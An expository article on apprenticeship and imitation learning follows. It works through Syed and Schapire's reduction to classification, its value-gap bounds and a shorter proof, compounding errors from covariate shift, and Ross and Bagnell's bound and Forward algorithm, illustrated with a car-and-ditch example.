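# Apprenticeship learning by reduction to classification, and inverse reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations

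## What does it mean to learn from an expert's demonstrations?

Apprenticeship learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the apprentice, learns a task by watching an agent that already does it well, the expert. The setting resembles reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it. But the apprentice can't observe the reward, and it still has to earn about as much as the expert does. Many authors call the same thing "imitation learning" or "learning from demonstration".

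People use demonstrations because reward functions are hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function needs a weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently state the weights. They reported that in practice engineers tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Demonstrating is often much easier, and the approach has spread well beyond driving. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) list helicopter flight, robot control and game-playing among its uses, and they also treat language models that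 generate text word by word as imitators.

### Early work

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built one of the early systems, a small neural network that turned a camera image of the road into a steering direction, and described it in *ALVINN* (1989). He trained this first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than on a driver's demonstrations. Each image was paired with the steering that would bring the vehicle back to the centre of the road. The network then drove a modified Chevy van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus.

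Two years later, the network was learning from a human driver instead of artificial images. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau reported that a person drove for about five minutes at about 4 miles per hour while the network learned to reproduce the person's steering. Afterwards it could drive the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, and could handle parts of the road it had not encountered in training.

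Pomerleau also recognised a problem with the method, which is that a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so a recording of good driving contains no examples of returning there. He therefore shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a metre, and corrected the steering direction for each of the 14 new images. This works for road-following because simple geometry determines how the driver would have steered from, say, a metre further left. In most tasks no such calculation is available, and much of the theory of behaviour cloning (training a policy by supervised learning on the expert's recorded states and actions) concerns what happens in those tasks.

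A separate line of work began in 1998, when Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem of finding the reward behind an agent's behaviour. According to the LessWrong entry on the subject, one of his motives was that the reward functions of humans and animals are not directly visible, so researchers would have to reverse-engineer them. Another was that a learned reward could be a useful step towards an apprentice. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms and identified the problem's central difficulty, that a large set of rewards fits the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng then brought the two lines of work together. Their algorithm estimates rewards along the way, but its purpose is to find a policy that performs as well as the expert's.

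### States, actions and value

Nearly all of this work models the task as a Markov decision process. At each step t, the agent is in some state sₜ and picks an action aₜ. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The first state is drawn from a start distribution ρ. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each state and action, which for convenience we take to be between 0 and 1. The task ends after H steps, where H is called the horizon.

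A policy π gives the probability πₜ(a | s) of taking action a in state s at step t. These probabilities may change from step to step, because an agent with two steps left can sensibly take actions that it would avoid with fifty left. A policy is stationary if it is the same at every step, and deterministic if it puts all its probability on a single action in each state.

Running a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the sequence s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H. Its probability is a product in which the policy and the dynamics take turns:

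ρ(s₁) · π₁(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π₂(a₂ | s₂) · … · π_H(a_H | s_H)

A different choice at step 3 changes which states occur from step 4 onwards. This doesn't happen in ordinary supervised learning, where mislabeling one photograph of a cat has no effect on which photograph comes next.

The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average over its trajectories:

J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

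With rewards between 0 and 1, the value lies between 0 and H.

Some authors, including Abbeel and Ng, prefer tasks that never end. They multiply the reward at step t (counting from zero) by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, so that later rewards count for less and the sum stays finite. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.99 is roughly equivalent to a horizon of 100. In practice, Abbeel and Ng cut their trajectories short. The discount makes this safe because, with γ = 0.99, everything after the first 917 steps adds at most 0.01 to the total.

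There is another way to write the value. The occupancy measure d_π(s, a) is the number of steps, in expectation, on which policy π is in state s and takes action a. It equals the probability of being in s and taking a at step 1, plus the same probability at step 2, and so on up to step H, and over all states and actions it sums to H. Multiplying visits by reward gives

J(π) = Σ d_π(s, a) · r(s, a)

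with the sum running over all states and actions. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present value in this form for discounted tasks, with discounted visits in place of plain counts. The policy and the dynamics affect the value only through d, and two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same value whatever the reward happens to be. For an apprentice that does not know the reward, that is a helpful fact.

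### A car, a road and a ditch

In a small example, a car drives for H = 100 steps. It earns 1 for each step on the road and 0 for each step in the ditch, and once in the ditch it never gets out. The expert always keeps straight, so it spends all 100 steps on the road and its value is 100.

Sun glare appears on the windscreen on 0.1% of steps, independently at each step, and has no effect on the road or the car. The expert drives straight through it. The apprentice drives straight when the view is clear but swerves into the ditch whenever there is glare. The step on which it swerves counts as its first step in the ditch. The state must record both the car's position and whether there is glare, so that the process is Markov.

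The apprentice's classification error, ε, is the probability that its action differs from the expert's in the states the expert visits. The expert meets glare on one step in a thousand, and the apprentice goes wrong on exactly those steps, so ε = 0.001, which is excellent by the usual standards of machine learning. Comparing the apprentice with recordings of 100 expert trips (10,000 steps) would reveal about ten disagreements. About nine trips in ten contain no glare, so a recording of a single trip would usually reveal none.

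Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, uses a similar task named Cliff, in which the learner can fall off an edge and never return. Both tasks are deliberately harsh. Real drivers can usually correct a bad turn of the wheel, and the theory has to treat separately how much that helps.

### The apprentice's problem

Take a Markov decision process and delete the reward. The apprentice learns from trajectories that the expert's policy π_E produced, and it must output a policy π_A of its own for which the value gap

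J(π_E) − J(π_A)

is small. Nobody can compute this gap from the demonstrations, since the reward inside J is the missing piece. A useful guarantee therefore has to cover every reward in some broad class, whichever of them is the true one. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (2010), assume only that the reward in each state lies between zero and some fixed maximum. Abbeel and Ng assume more, namely that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the apprentice can observe, such as whether the car has just hit another car.

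Foster and colleagues stress that the "expert" in their analysis can be any policy, good or bad, and that the gap between its value and the apprentice's can be negative if the apprentice does better. Many apprenticeship learning algorithms are harder than reinforcement learning, because they use a reinforcement learning solver as a subroutine and so have all its difficulties, even though, as Syed and Schapire point out, doing as well as a given expert is a weaker demand than finding the best possible policy. This was part of the reason Syed and Schapire looked at classification instead.

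### Copying, matching and explaining

An apprentice can try to copy the expert's actions, match the expert's return (the total reward it earns), or recover the expert's reward function. Success at one of these aims does not guarantee success at the others, and papers in this field do not always state which one they pursue.

Copying is the easiest to measure, by counting how often the apprentice disagrees with the expert on demonstrations set aside for testing. But this count treats all disagreements alike. Arora and Doshi warn that two policies may differ in only one state, and that the action in that state may decide the outcome of the whole task. The glare in the driving example is such a case. A high error rate can also be harmless. Syed and Schapire describe an optimal expert that, in every state, picks one of two actions at random with equal probability. Both actions must then be optimal,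 so a deterministic apprentice that always takes one of the two is also optimal, even though it disagrees with the expert half the time.

Most users want the apprentice to match the expert's return, and Swamy states the goal as the apprentice's value equalling the expert's. Arora and Doshi similarly recommend judging inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that infer a reward from behaviour, by comparing the value of the learned policy with the value of the expert's, both under the true reward. The tester must therefore know the true reward. That is possible in a benchmark, where the researcher writes the reward and hides it from the learner, but not with a real driver.

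A learner can instead try to recover the expert's reward, but several rewards can fit the same demonstrations. Arora and Doshi note that comparing two rewards number by number makes little sense, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything the expert does. In the driving example, a reward of 1 for keeping the wheel straight, wherever the car is, fits the expert's behaviour as well as a reward of 1 for staying on the road. The difference is harmless on a straight road, but the two rewards make different steering optimal when the road bends.

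The bend also shows why learning the reward can be useful. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with observing that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. A slight change in the dynamics can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still describes what the expert wanted. But an apprentice that will drive on the same road as the expert doesn't need to recover the reward. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover it, and they prove that the algorithm's policy still performs nearly as well as the expert's. Even with the correct reward, an apprentice must still find a policy that earns it.

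### What the apprentice has to work with

The smallest value gap we can guarantee depends on what the apprentice may do besides look at recordings. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three settings, and the distinction matters for nearly every result in the field.

In what Foster and colleagues call offline imitation learning, the apprentice receives a fixed set of recorded expert trajectories and has no further contact with the task or the expert. Behaviour cloning needs only these trajectories.

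When the dynamics are known, the apprentice is given the recordings along with P and the start distribution, or a simulator of them. It can find out which states its own policy would reach, but it still observes no rewards. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, this setting is common in robotics, where engineers often have an accurate simulator of the machine but no good description of what the operator wants it to do.

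With an interactive expert, the apprentice can ask what the expert would do in states the apprentice has reached. In the version that Foster and colleagues study, the apprentice runs its own policy for a number of episodes, and the expert gives the action it would take in every state visited. Foster and colleagues observe that such access to an expert can be costly or infeasible, and that offline methods still dominate in practice.

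A learner can both use a simulator and question the expert. In the lecture course *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, He and Cevher (2023) treat these as independent choices. The demonstrations may be recorded trajectories or answers to queries, and in either case the dynamics may be known or unknown.

In the driving example, each kind of access supplies different information. The recordings never show the ditch, because the expert never enters it. With a simulator, the learner could find out that a swerve puts the car in the ditch for the rest of the trip. Since the expert spends no time there, this strongly suggests that swerving is a mistake, even without a reward. Asking the expert questions adds little here. The expert can say "keep straight" when there is glare, but the recordings already contain that advice at the same rate of one step in a thousand, and no advice can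 get the car out once it is in the ditch.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks with a finite number of states. In the worst case, being able to question the expert does not improve the value gap that an apprentice can guarantee, but knowing the dynamics does, at least when the expert is deterministic. These worst-case results allow for mistakes that cannot be undone, so questions could still help much more when the apprentice can recover, as when a car can steer back out of a ditch.

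## How does imitation become a classification problem?

Behaviour cloning treats each recorded state as an example and the expert's action there as its label, so the trained classifier is the apprentice's policy. Engineers had worked this way since Pomerleau's self-driving van, mostly without theory. Syed and Schapire asked how much reward such an apprentice can lose, given how often its classifier is wrong. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell published a similar analysis in the same year, but only for deterministic experts.

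### Learning reductions

Syed and Schapire's result is a reduction. *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks* (Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues, 2005) informally describes a reduction as a learning program that solves one task by calling a solver for another, without looking inside the solver. Any progress on the second task carries over to the first. Syed and Schapire trace the idea to a 2003 paper by Bianca Zadrozny, John Langford and Naoki Abe.

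*Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) describes a simple reduction called one-against-all. Suppose a program has to sort images of handwritten digits into ten classes using an algorithm that can only learn yes-or-no questions. The program trains ten classifiers, one per digit, each on a question such as "is this a 0?", and picks the digit whose classifier outputs yes. If the ten classifiers are wrong on a fraction ε of images on average, the program picks the wrong digit for at most a fraction 9ε of images. An average classifier error of 1% therefore guarantees an error of at most 9% on the original task.

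Beygelzimer and colleagues' 2005 formal definition of a reduction requires a function g such that the error on the original task is at most g(ε), where ε is the largest error among the classifiers the solver returned. The function must be continuous and never decrease, with g(0) = 0, so that perfect classifiers yield a perfect solution. The guarantee is relative, in that a good classifier also solves the original problem, but finding one isn't guaranteed. Reductions are used here to solve a problem, though complexity theorists often use them to show that a problem is hard.

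*On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (2024) defines a reduction as a pair of maps. One turns data for the original task into data for the new task, and the other turns a solution to the new task into a solution to the original. In apprenticeship learning, the first map splits trajectories into state-action pairs, and the second combines classifiers into a policy.

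### From trajectories to classifiers

Suppose the apprentice has m trajectories that the expert produced independently. Taking the state and action at one step, say step 40, from each trajectory gives m pairs. These pairs are independent because they come from separate trajectories, and they all follow the joint distribution of the expert's state and action at step 40. Standard theorems about classifiers require this kind of independence. Two pairs from the same trajectory would violate it, since a car that is on the road at step 40 will almost certainly be on the road at step 41.

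The apprentice gives the m pairs and a set of candidate classifiers to a classification algorithm. Syed and Schapire assume that the algorithm has a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. For any chosen tolerance and failure probability, the algorithm returns, except with that probability, a classifier whose error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most the tolerance. The number of examples it needs grows only polynomially as the tolerance and failure probability shrink. Syed points out in his doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (2010), that this is the "agnostic" form of PAC learning. Unlike the original form, it does not assume that some candidate is perfect.

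The apprentice repeats the procedure for every step, which produces H classifiers, and allows each a failure probability of at most δ/H. By the union bound, the probability that at least one classifier fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, H · δ/H = δ, so all of them succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. (Syed and Schapire print the confidence for each classifier as 1 − 1/(Hδ), which must be a slip for 1 − δ/H.) At step t, the apprentice takes the action that the t-th classifier predicts.

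The apprentice's policy π_A is therefore deterministic and may change from step to step. Syed and Schapire's Assumption 1 is that at every step t, when the expert's policy generates the state and the action, the probability that π_A would have chosen a different action in that state is at most ε. Their theorems use nothing else about the classifiers, so they also apply to an apprentice that reached the same accuracy in some other way.

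Training a separate classifier for each step makes the proof easy but wastes data. In the driving example, 100 recorded trips contain about ten steps with glare, and a single classifier for the whole trip would probably learn from all ten. With one classifier per step, each gets 100 examples, and about nine in ten classifiers have no examples with glare. An engineer would normally pool the data from all steps when the expert behaves the same way at every step, as this driver does.

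### A bound for any expert

Write Rmax for the upper limit that Syed and Schapire place on the reward in any state. No apprentice can then lose more than H · Rmax. Their Theorem 1 holds for any expert, good or bad, deterministic or random:

J(π_E) − J(π_A) ≤ 2√ε · H² · Rmax

Classification theory alone doesn't supply this, because it assumes that a classifier will be used on the same kind of examples it was trained on. The step-40 classifier was trained on states that the expert reaches at step 40, but by then the apprentice has taken 39 actions of its own and may be in a state the expert never reaches.

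The proof begins with a threshold ε₁ between 0 and 1. A state is good at a given step if the expert takes the apprentice's action there with probability at least 1 − ε₁, and bad otherwise. In a bad state, the two disagree with probability more than ε₁. Since they disagree with probability at most ε overall, the expert is in a bad state with probability at most ε/ε₁ (Lemma 1). For example, with ε = 0.001 and ε₁ = 0.1, at most 1% of the expert's states at each step are bad.

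Syed and Schapire then define a "dummy" policy that they use only in the proof. It copies the expert in good states, including any randomness in the expert's choice, and takes the apprentice's action in bad states. The proof compares the dummy first with the expert and then with the apprentice.

The dummy and the expert behave identically except in bad states. At each step the expert is in a bad state with probability at most ε/ε₁, so by the union bound it meets one during a trajectory of H steps with probability at most H · ε/ε₁. The dummy does just as well as the expert if the expert meets no bad state, and otherwise loses at most the whole reward of a trajectory, H · Rmax. The dummy's value is therefore at most (ε/ε₁) · H² · Rmax below the expert's, which is Lemma 3.

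Lemma 2 bounds how far the apprentice's value can fall below the dummy's. In every state, the dummy takes the apprentice's action with probability at least 1 − ε₁. By the union bound, it departs from the apprentice's choices at least once in a trajectory with probability at most ε₁ · H. Such a trajectory accounts for at most H · Rmax of reward, so the apprentice's value is at most ε₁ · H² · Rmax below the dummy's.

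Adding the two losses gives

J(π_E) − J(π_A) ≤ (ε₁ + ε/ε₁) · H² · Rmax

With a low threshold, the first term is small but many states count as bad, and a high threshold does the opposite. The sum is smallest at ε₁ = √ε, where both terms equal √ε, which gives the theorem.

### A shorter proof without the square root

In any given state, a deterministic expert either always or never takes the apprentice's action. Assumption 1 then means that the two policies agree in all but a fraction ε of the expert's states at each step. Lemma 3 therefore applies directly, with no threshold and no dummy, and gives a gap of at most ε · H² · Rmax. For small ε this bound is much tighter than Theorem 1, so the square root in Theorem 1 seems to come from allowing a random expert.

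But a random expert doesn't require it either. We can compare each action in a trajectory generated by the expert with the action the apprentice would have chosen in the same state. By Assumption 1, the chance that they disagree is at most ε at each step, so the chance of any disagreement in H steps is at most εH.

Such a trajectory is at least as likely under the apprentice's policy as under the expert's. In the product that gives its probability, the start distribution and the dynamics contribute the same factors for both agents. The apprentice is deterministic, so its policy contributes a factor of 1 at each step, while the expert's contributes at most 1. The apprentice therefore earns at least as much from these trajectories as the expert does. The remaining trajectories have a total probability of at most εH, and none is worth more than H · Rmax, so

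J(π_E) − J(π_A) ≤ ε · H² · Rmax

for any expert whatsoever.

This is essentially Syed and Schapire's proof of Lemma 2. They stated that lemma for two policies that nearly agree in every state, and they used Lemma 1 to get from an average over states to a claim about each state. The union bound in the proof needs only the average, so this use of Lemma 1 is unnecessary, and it introduces the square root.

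Rajaraman and colleagues proved a more general version in 2020, in which the apprentice may also act at random. They measure disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the expert and the apprentice give to any set of actions. If the apprentice always takes one particular action, this distance is the probability that the expert takes another, so averaging it over the expert's states gives the classification error ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the gap by the smaller of H and εH².

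The proof uses a chain of hybrid policies. The first is the apprentice's policy, the next follows the expert for one step and the apprentice after that, and each later hybrid follows the expert for one more step, until the expert controls the whole trajectory. Neighbouring hybrids differ in a single decision, made in a state that the expert's policy has reached. Changing the decision at step t changes the expected reward at each of the H − t + 1 steps from t onwards by at most the total variation distance at step t. Rounding H − t + 1 up to H and adding up the changes gives the bound εH². Because the errors at different steps add, ε only needs to be the average error over the H steps, and good classifiers at other steps can offset a poor one.

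For tasks with discounted rewards, *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives a bound of 2Rmax/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance, where Rmax now limits the absolute value of the reward. This bound is also quadratic, since 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon. A square root reappears when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, replaces total variation, because one measure has to be converted into the other.

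### A bound for a good expert

Syed and Schapire's second theorem concerns experts who are close to optimal. Write Δ for the expert's suboptimality, the difference between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the expert's. Theorem 2 says that

J(π_E) − J(π_A) ≤ 4ε · H³ · Rmax + Δ

When the expert is optimal, Δ is zero and halving the classification error halves the bound, whereas under Theorem 1 the error must fall to a quarter to do the same. Syed and Schapire concluded that it takes far fewer demonstrations to imitate a good expert with the same guarantee.

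The proof keeps the dummy policy and Lemma 3, but replaces Lemma 2, which compares the dummy with the apprentice. Lemma 2 assumes the worst case for every trajectory in which the dummy departs from the apprentice's choices: the dummy earns the maximum reward and the apprentice earns nothing. If the dummy is already close to optimal, its rare departures can't be worth that much.

To make this precise, Syed and Schapire define a mixed policy. The clearest description is in Syed's dissertation, which presents it as a random procedure. At each step, the policy takes the apprentice's action with probability 1 − ε₁. With probability ε₁, it takes the action that would be best if the dummy took over from the next step onwards.

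By Lemma 4, this mixed policy has at least as high a value as the dummy. The dummy takes the apprentice's action with probability at least 1 − ε₁ and spreads the remaining probability over other actions. The mixed policy moves that remainder, and perhaps some of the probability on the apprentice's action, to the best action. This cannot reduce the expected total reward from that step onward, and backward induction from the last step extends the result to the whole trajectory.

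The coin favours the apprentice at all H steps with probability (1 − ε₁)^H, which is at least 1 − ε₁H. In that case the mixed policy is simply the apprentice's policy. In every other case its value is at most that of an optimal policy π*. Lemma 5 puts these facts together:

J(mixed) ≤ (1 − ε₁H) · J(π_A) + ε₁H · J(π*)

Lemma 4 lets us put the dummy's value on the left-hand side instead. If ε₁ is below 1/H, rearranging shows that the apprentice's value falls below the dummy's by at most ε₁H/(1 − ε₁H) times the dummy's suboptimality (Lemma 6). If the dummy were optimal, this bound would be zero, and the apprentice would lose nothing by ignoring the dummy's rarer actions.

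The dummy's suboptimality is at most Δ plus the loss from Lemma 3. Setting the threshold ε₁ to 1/(2H) makes the fraction ε₁H/(1 − ε₁H) equal to 1. Lemma 3 then contributes 2εH³ · Rmax twice, once directly and once through the dummy's suboptimality, and Δ enters once. The total, 4εH³ · Rmax + Δ, is the bound in Theorem 2. For an optimal expert, no other threshold gives a smaller bound. The bound has an extra factor of H compared with Theorem 1 because the threshold must be set this low.

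If the expert is only nearly optimal, the bound in Theorem 2 includes the term Δ however good the classifier is. With ε = 0 the apprentice copies the expert perfectly and loses nothing, yet the theorem still allows a loss of Δ. So unless the expert is optimal, the theorem does not strictly meet the 2005 definition of a reduction, which requires g(0) = 0. Syed therefore claims only that the bound scales with ε when Δ is at most on the order of εH³ · Rmax. A short calculation also shows that if Δ exceeds a quarter of H · Rmax, Theorem 2 is weaker than Theorem 1 at every value of ε.

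The shorter proof further weakens the claim that good experts allow a better guarantee. Its bound, εH² · Rmax, is smaller than the first term of Theorem 2 by a factor of 4H and holds for every expert. Halving the classification error therefore halves the bound, however well the expert performs. The difference between √ε for arbitrary experts and ε for good ones, which Syed and Schapire presented as the more interesting of their two contributions, comes from the proofs they used rather than the quality of the expert.

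### The bounds in numbers

In a task of 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, an apprentice can earn at most 100 less than the expert. If the apprentice disagrees with the expert on one step in a thousand, Theorem 1 limits this loss to 632, and Theorem 2, which assumes an optimal expert, limits it to 4,000. Both limits are uninformative here because they exceed the maximum possible loss.

| Bound | Largest loss allowed at ε = 0.001 | ε at which the bound falls to 100 | ε that guarantees a loss of at most 1 | Trips needed to check that ε at one step |
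|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1, 2√ε · H² (any expert) | 632 | 0.000025 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion |
| Theorem 2, 4εH³ (optimal expert) | 4,000 | 0.000025 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 million |
| Shorter proof, εH² (any expert) | 10 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

The last column uses a statistical rule of thumb that 95% confidence in an error rate below ε requires about 3/ε independent examples with no errors. Each recorded trip provides one independent example for each step.

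For an optimal expert, Theorem 2 gives the tighter bound whenever either of the two published theorems is informative. The bounds are equal at ε = 1/(4H²), which here is 0.000025, and both are then 100, the most that the apprentice could lose. Theorem 2's bound is smaller when ε is below this value, and Theorem 1's is smaller when ε is above it, but there both bounds exceed 100 and are useless.

The shorter proof guarantees a loss of at most 10 when the error rate is one in a thousand. The apprentice that swerves at glare has exactly this error rate, and its average loss, calculated directly, is about 4.9. Much of the remaining difference arises because the proof counts every disagreement as losing the whole trip, even when it happens near the end. Using the exact number of remaining steps in the hybrid-policy argument lowers the bound to ε · H(H + 1)/2, or 5.05. The bound in Theorem 1 is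 therefore more than a hundred times too high in this example.

### When the expert acts at random

Syed and Schapire explain the idea behind Theorem 2 with an example in which an optimal expert picks at random between two actions. A deterministic apprentice achieves the same value despite disagreeing with the expert half the time. Here ε is 1/2, so Theorem 2 bounds the loss by 2H³ · Rmax. For a 100-step task with Rmax = 1, that bound is two million, although the true loss is zero. Theorem 1 gives a bound of about 14,000, and the shorter proof gives 5,000. The example makes it plausible that good experts are easier to imitate, but it lies far outside the range where Theorem 2 gives an informative bound.

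The mixed-policy argument does cover the example if we stop before the last approximation. If ε₁ = 1/2 and the expert's policy replaces the dummy, then by Lemma 4 the mixed policy is worth at least as much as the expert's, so it is optimal. Its value is an average over all sequences of coin tosses, and no sequence can produce a policy that is better than optimal, so every sequence with positive probability must produce an optimal policy. The sequence that follows the apprentice at every step has positive probability, (1/2)^H, so the apprentice is optimal. Lemma 5 loses this result because it replaces (1/2)^H with 1 − H/2, which is negative for any task longer than two steps.

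Beygelzimer and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a guarantee in terms of error becomes vacuous when the labels are noisy, because even the best classifier has a large error. Their remedy is to measure regret, the difference between a classifier's error and the smallest error any classifier can achieve. If the expert chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, no classifier can have an error below 1/2, so an apprentice with an error of 1/2 has zero regret.

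If the expert is optimal, an apprentice with zero regret does as well as the expert. It always takes one of the expert's most likely actions, which is optimal and leads to states the expert also reaches. This can fail when the expert is suboptimal. Suppose that at every step the expert takes an action worth 0 with probability 0.6 and an action worth 1 with probability 0.4. A deterministic apprentice with zero regret always takes the first action and earns nothing, while the expert earns 40 on average over 100 steps. In this respect good experts are easier to imitate, although Theorem 2 expresses this only indirectly.

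Even when the expert is optimal, an apprentice with small but positive regret can lose much of the reward. Suppose the expert goes left or right at random in each of the first ten steps, with both choices equally good, and every sequence of turns leads to a different place. The apprentice always goes left, so every trip takes it to a place the expert reaches only once in 1,024 trips on average. If the apprentice has learned the wrong action there, its regret at step 11 rises by less than 0.001, but it could lose the reward from all 90 remaining steps.

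An apprentice that randomises as the expert does would avoid both problems, and the total variation bound of Rajaraman and colleagues applies to it. But estimating probabilities takes more data than learning which action a deterministic expert takes. Rajaraman and colleagues note that even in a task with a single state, the distance between the estimated and true probabilities shrinks only like √(|A|/N), where |A| is the number of actions and N the number of trajectories. With a deterministic expert, the classification error shrinks like 1/N. They conclude that the reduction is a loose way to analyse random experts, and they get a better guarantee by directly analysing an apprentice trained with logarithmic loss.

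### What the reduction avoids and what it assumes

Unlike earlier apprenticeship learning algorithms, the reduction needs neither known reward features nor a reinforcement learning solver. It uses no reward, and its bound holds simultaneously for every reward between 0 and Rmax. It calls a classification algorithm H times and does no planning. It also needs no simulator, because the dynamics are used only in the proof.

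Researchers had already reduced reinforcement learning to simpler problems such as classification and regression. According to Syed and Schapire, all of that work assumed that the learner knows the true rewards and can interact with the task, neither of which is true of their apprentice.

The reduction requires a finite number of actions, so a steering angle, for example, has to become a choice among a fixed set of directions. The apprentice must also start from the same distribution of states as the expert and face the same dynamics. A bound for a car on a dry road doesn't apply to the same car on ice, where an action that matches the expert's may lead to a different state.

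The strongest requirement is that the classifier be accurate. The PAC guarantee only ensures an error close to that of the best candidate classifier, which may itself be inaccurate. If that classifier disagrees with the expert in 5% of states, more demonstrations won't bring ε below 0.05. In a 100-step task, even the shorter proof then gives a bound of 500. Its bound is informative only when ε is below 1/H, which means fewer than one disagreement per trajectory on average.

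## Why do small mistakes add up over a long task?

An apprentice that disagrees with the expert on one step in a thousand makes, on average, a tenth of a mistake in a trip of 100 steps. In the driving example, it still loses 4.9 steps' worth of reward, because its earlier actions take it to states, such as the ditch, that are missing from the recordings.

Covariate shift is a difference between training inputs and later inputs. Usually something outside the classifier causes it, such as a hospital buying a new scanner, but an apprentice causes it through its own actions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns from a human driver when to brake. People brake for many steps in a row, so if the classifier's input includes the previous action, repeating that action is almost always the right prediction. If the car then brakes once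 by mistake, that mistake becomes part of the next input, and the car keeps braking. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal this problem, because the previous action in a recording is always the human's.

### The loss, step by step

The car earns nothing at step t if there has been glare at any step up to and including t. The probability of t steps without glare is 0.999ᵗ, so the expected loss over the trip is

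Σ (1 − 0.999ᵗ) ≈ 4.9, summed over t = 1, …, 100

Leaving out the step of the swerve itself would change the exponent to t − 1 and the total to 4.8. For small ε, each term is close to εt, and the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, about half of 100², so the loss grows roughly with the square of the horizon. Doubling the length of the trip raises the loss from 4.9 to 18.8, nearly four times as much.

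If a grass verge replaces the ditch, the car rolls back onto the road one step after a swerve, whatever the apprentice does. Each swerve then adds 1 to the loss, and the average trip contains 0.1 swerves, so the average loss falls to 0.1. Doubling the length of the trip only doubles the loss. The classifier and its ε are unchanged, and no test on the expert's recordings could distinguish the two roads.

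Small mistakes also add up when a program labels a sequence of items. In *Behavioral Cloning*, Sokolov (2018) works through an example by Kääriäinen in which a program labels each item 0 or 1, using each label to help predict the next. During training, the previous label is always correct. Suppose all the true labels in a sequence are the same, and the program switches away from the preceding label with probability ε. After one mistake, every label is wrong until another mistake switches the program back. For small ε, the expected number of wrong labels in a sequence of length T is about εT²/2. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the exact formula gives 4.7 wrong labels, compared with 0.1 if mistakes were independent.

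### Ross and Bagnell's bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss grows at most with the square of the horizon. For a deterministic expert and rewards between 0 and 1,

J(π_E) − J(π_A) ≤ εH²

which is the bound that the shorter proof gives for Syed and Schapire's setting. Ross and Bagnell's own proof splits each step into two cases. If the apprentice has made no mistake so far, it is in a state that the expert would also have reached, and it can lose reward only by making a mistake now. If it has already made one, the proof writes off the reward for that step altogether. The chance of a mistake at or before step t is at most εt. Adding this up over all steps gives εH(H + 1)/2, which they round up to εH².

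Their small example with three states and two actions reaches the bound exactly. Every run starts in state s₀, where the expert takes action a₁ and moves to s₁. It then stays in s₁ for the rest of the task by taking a₂. The expert never visits s₂, though it would take a₁ there. With probability εH, the apprentice takes the wrong action in s₀, lands in s₂ and keeps taking a₂, which is wrong at every step. Since the expert spends one of its H steps in s₀, the apprentice's error rate in the expert's states is εH/H = ε. But the apprentice gets all H steps wrong with probability εH, so it gets εH² steps wrong on average.

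With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, this apprentice gets the first step wrong in one run out of ten and loses 10 on average. The car loses half as much because its mistakes can fall anywhere in the trip.

### Two early remedies, Forward and SMILe

Ross and Bagnell proposed two algorithms that ask an interactive expert for labels in the states the apprentice reaches.

Forward trains a separate policy for each step. The policy for step 1 learns from the expert's demonstrations. The learner then runs it for one step, asks the expert what to do in the resulting states, and trains the policy for step 2 on the answers. When the learner reaches step 40, the 39 earlier policies are already fixed, so the training states follow exactly the distribution that the step-40 policy will meet in use. Syed and Schapire's apprentice also has a separate classifier for every step, but it trains the step-40 classifier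 on states the expert reached rather than states the apprentice reached. Forward needs H rounds of training, one after another, and has no usable policy until the last round is done, which makes it unworkable for a task of 10,000 steps or one without a fixed length.

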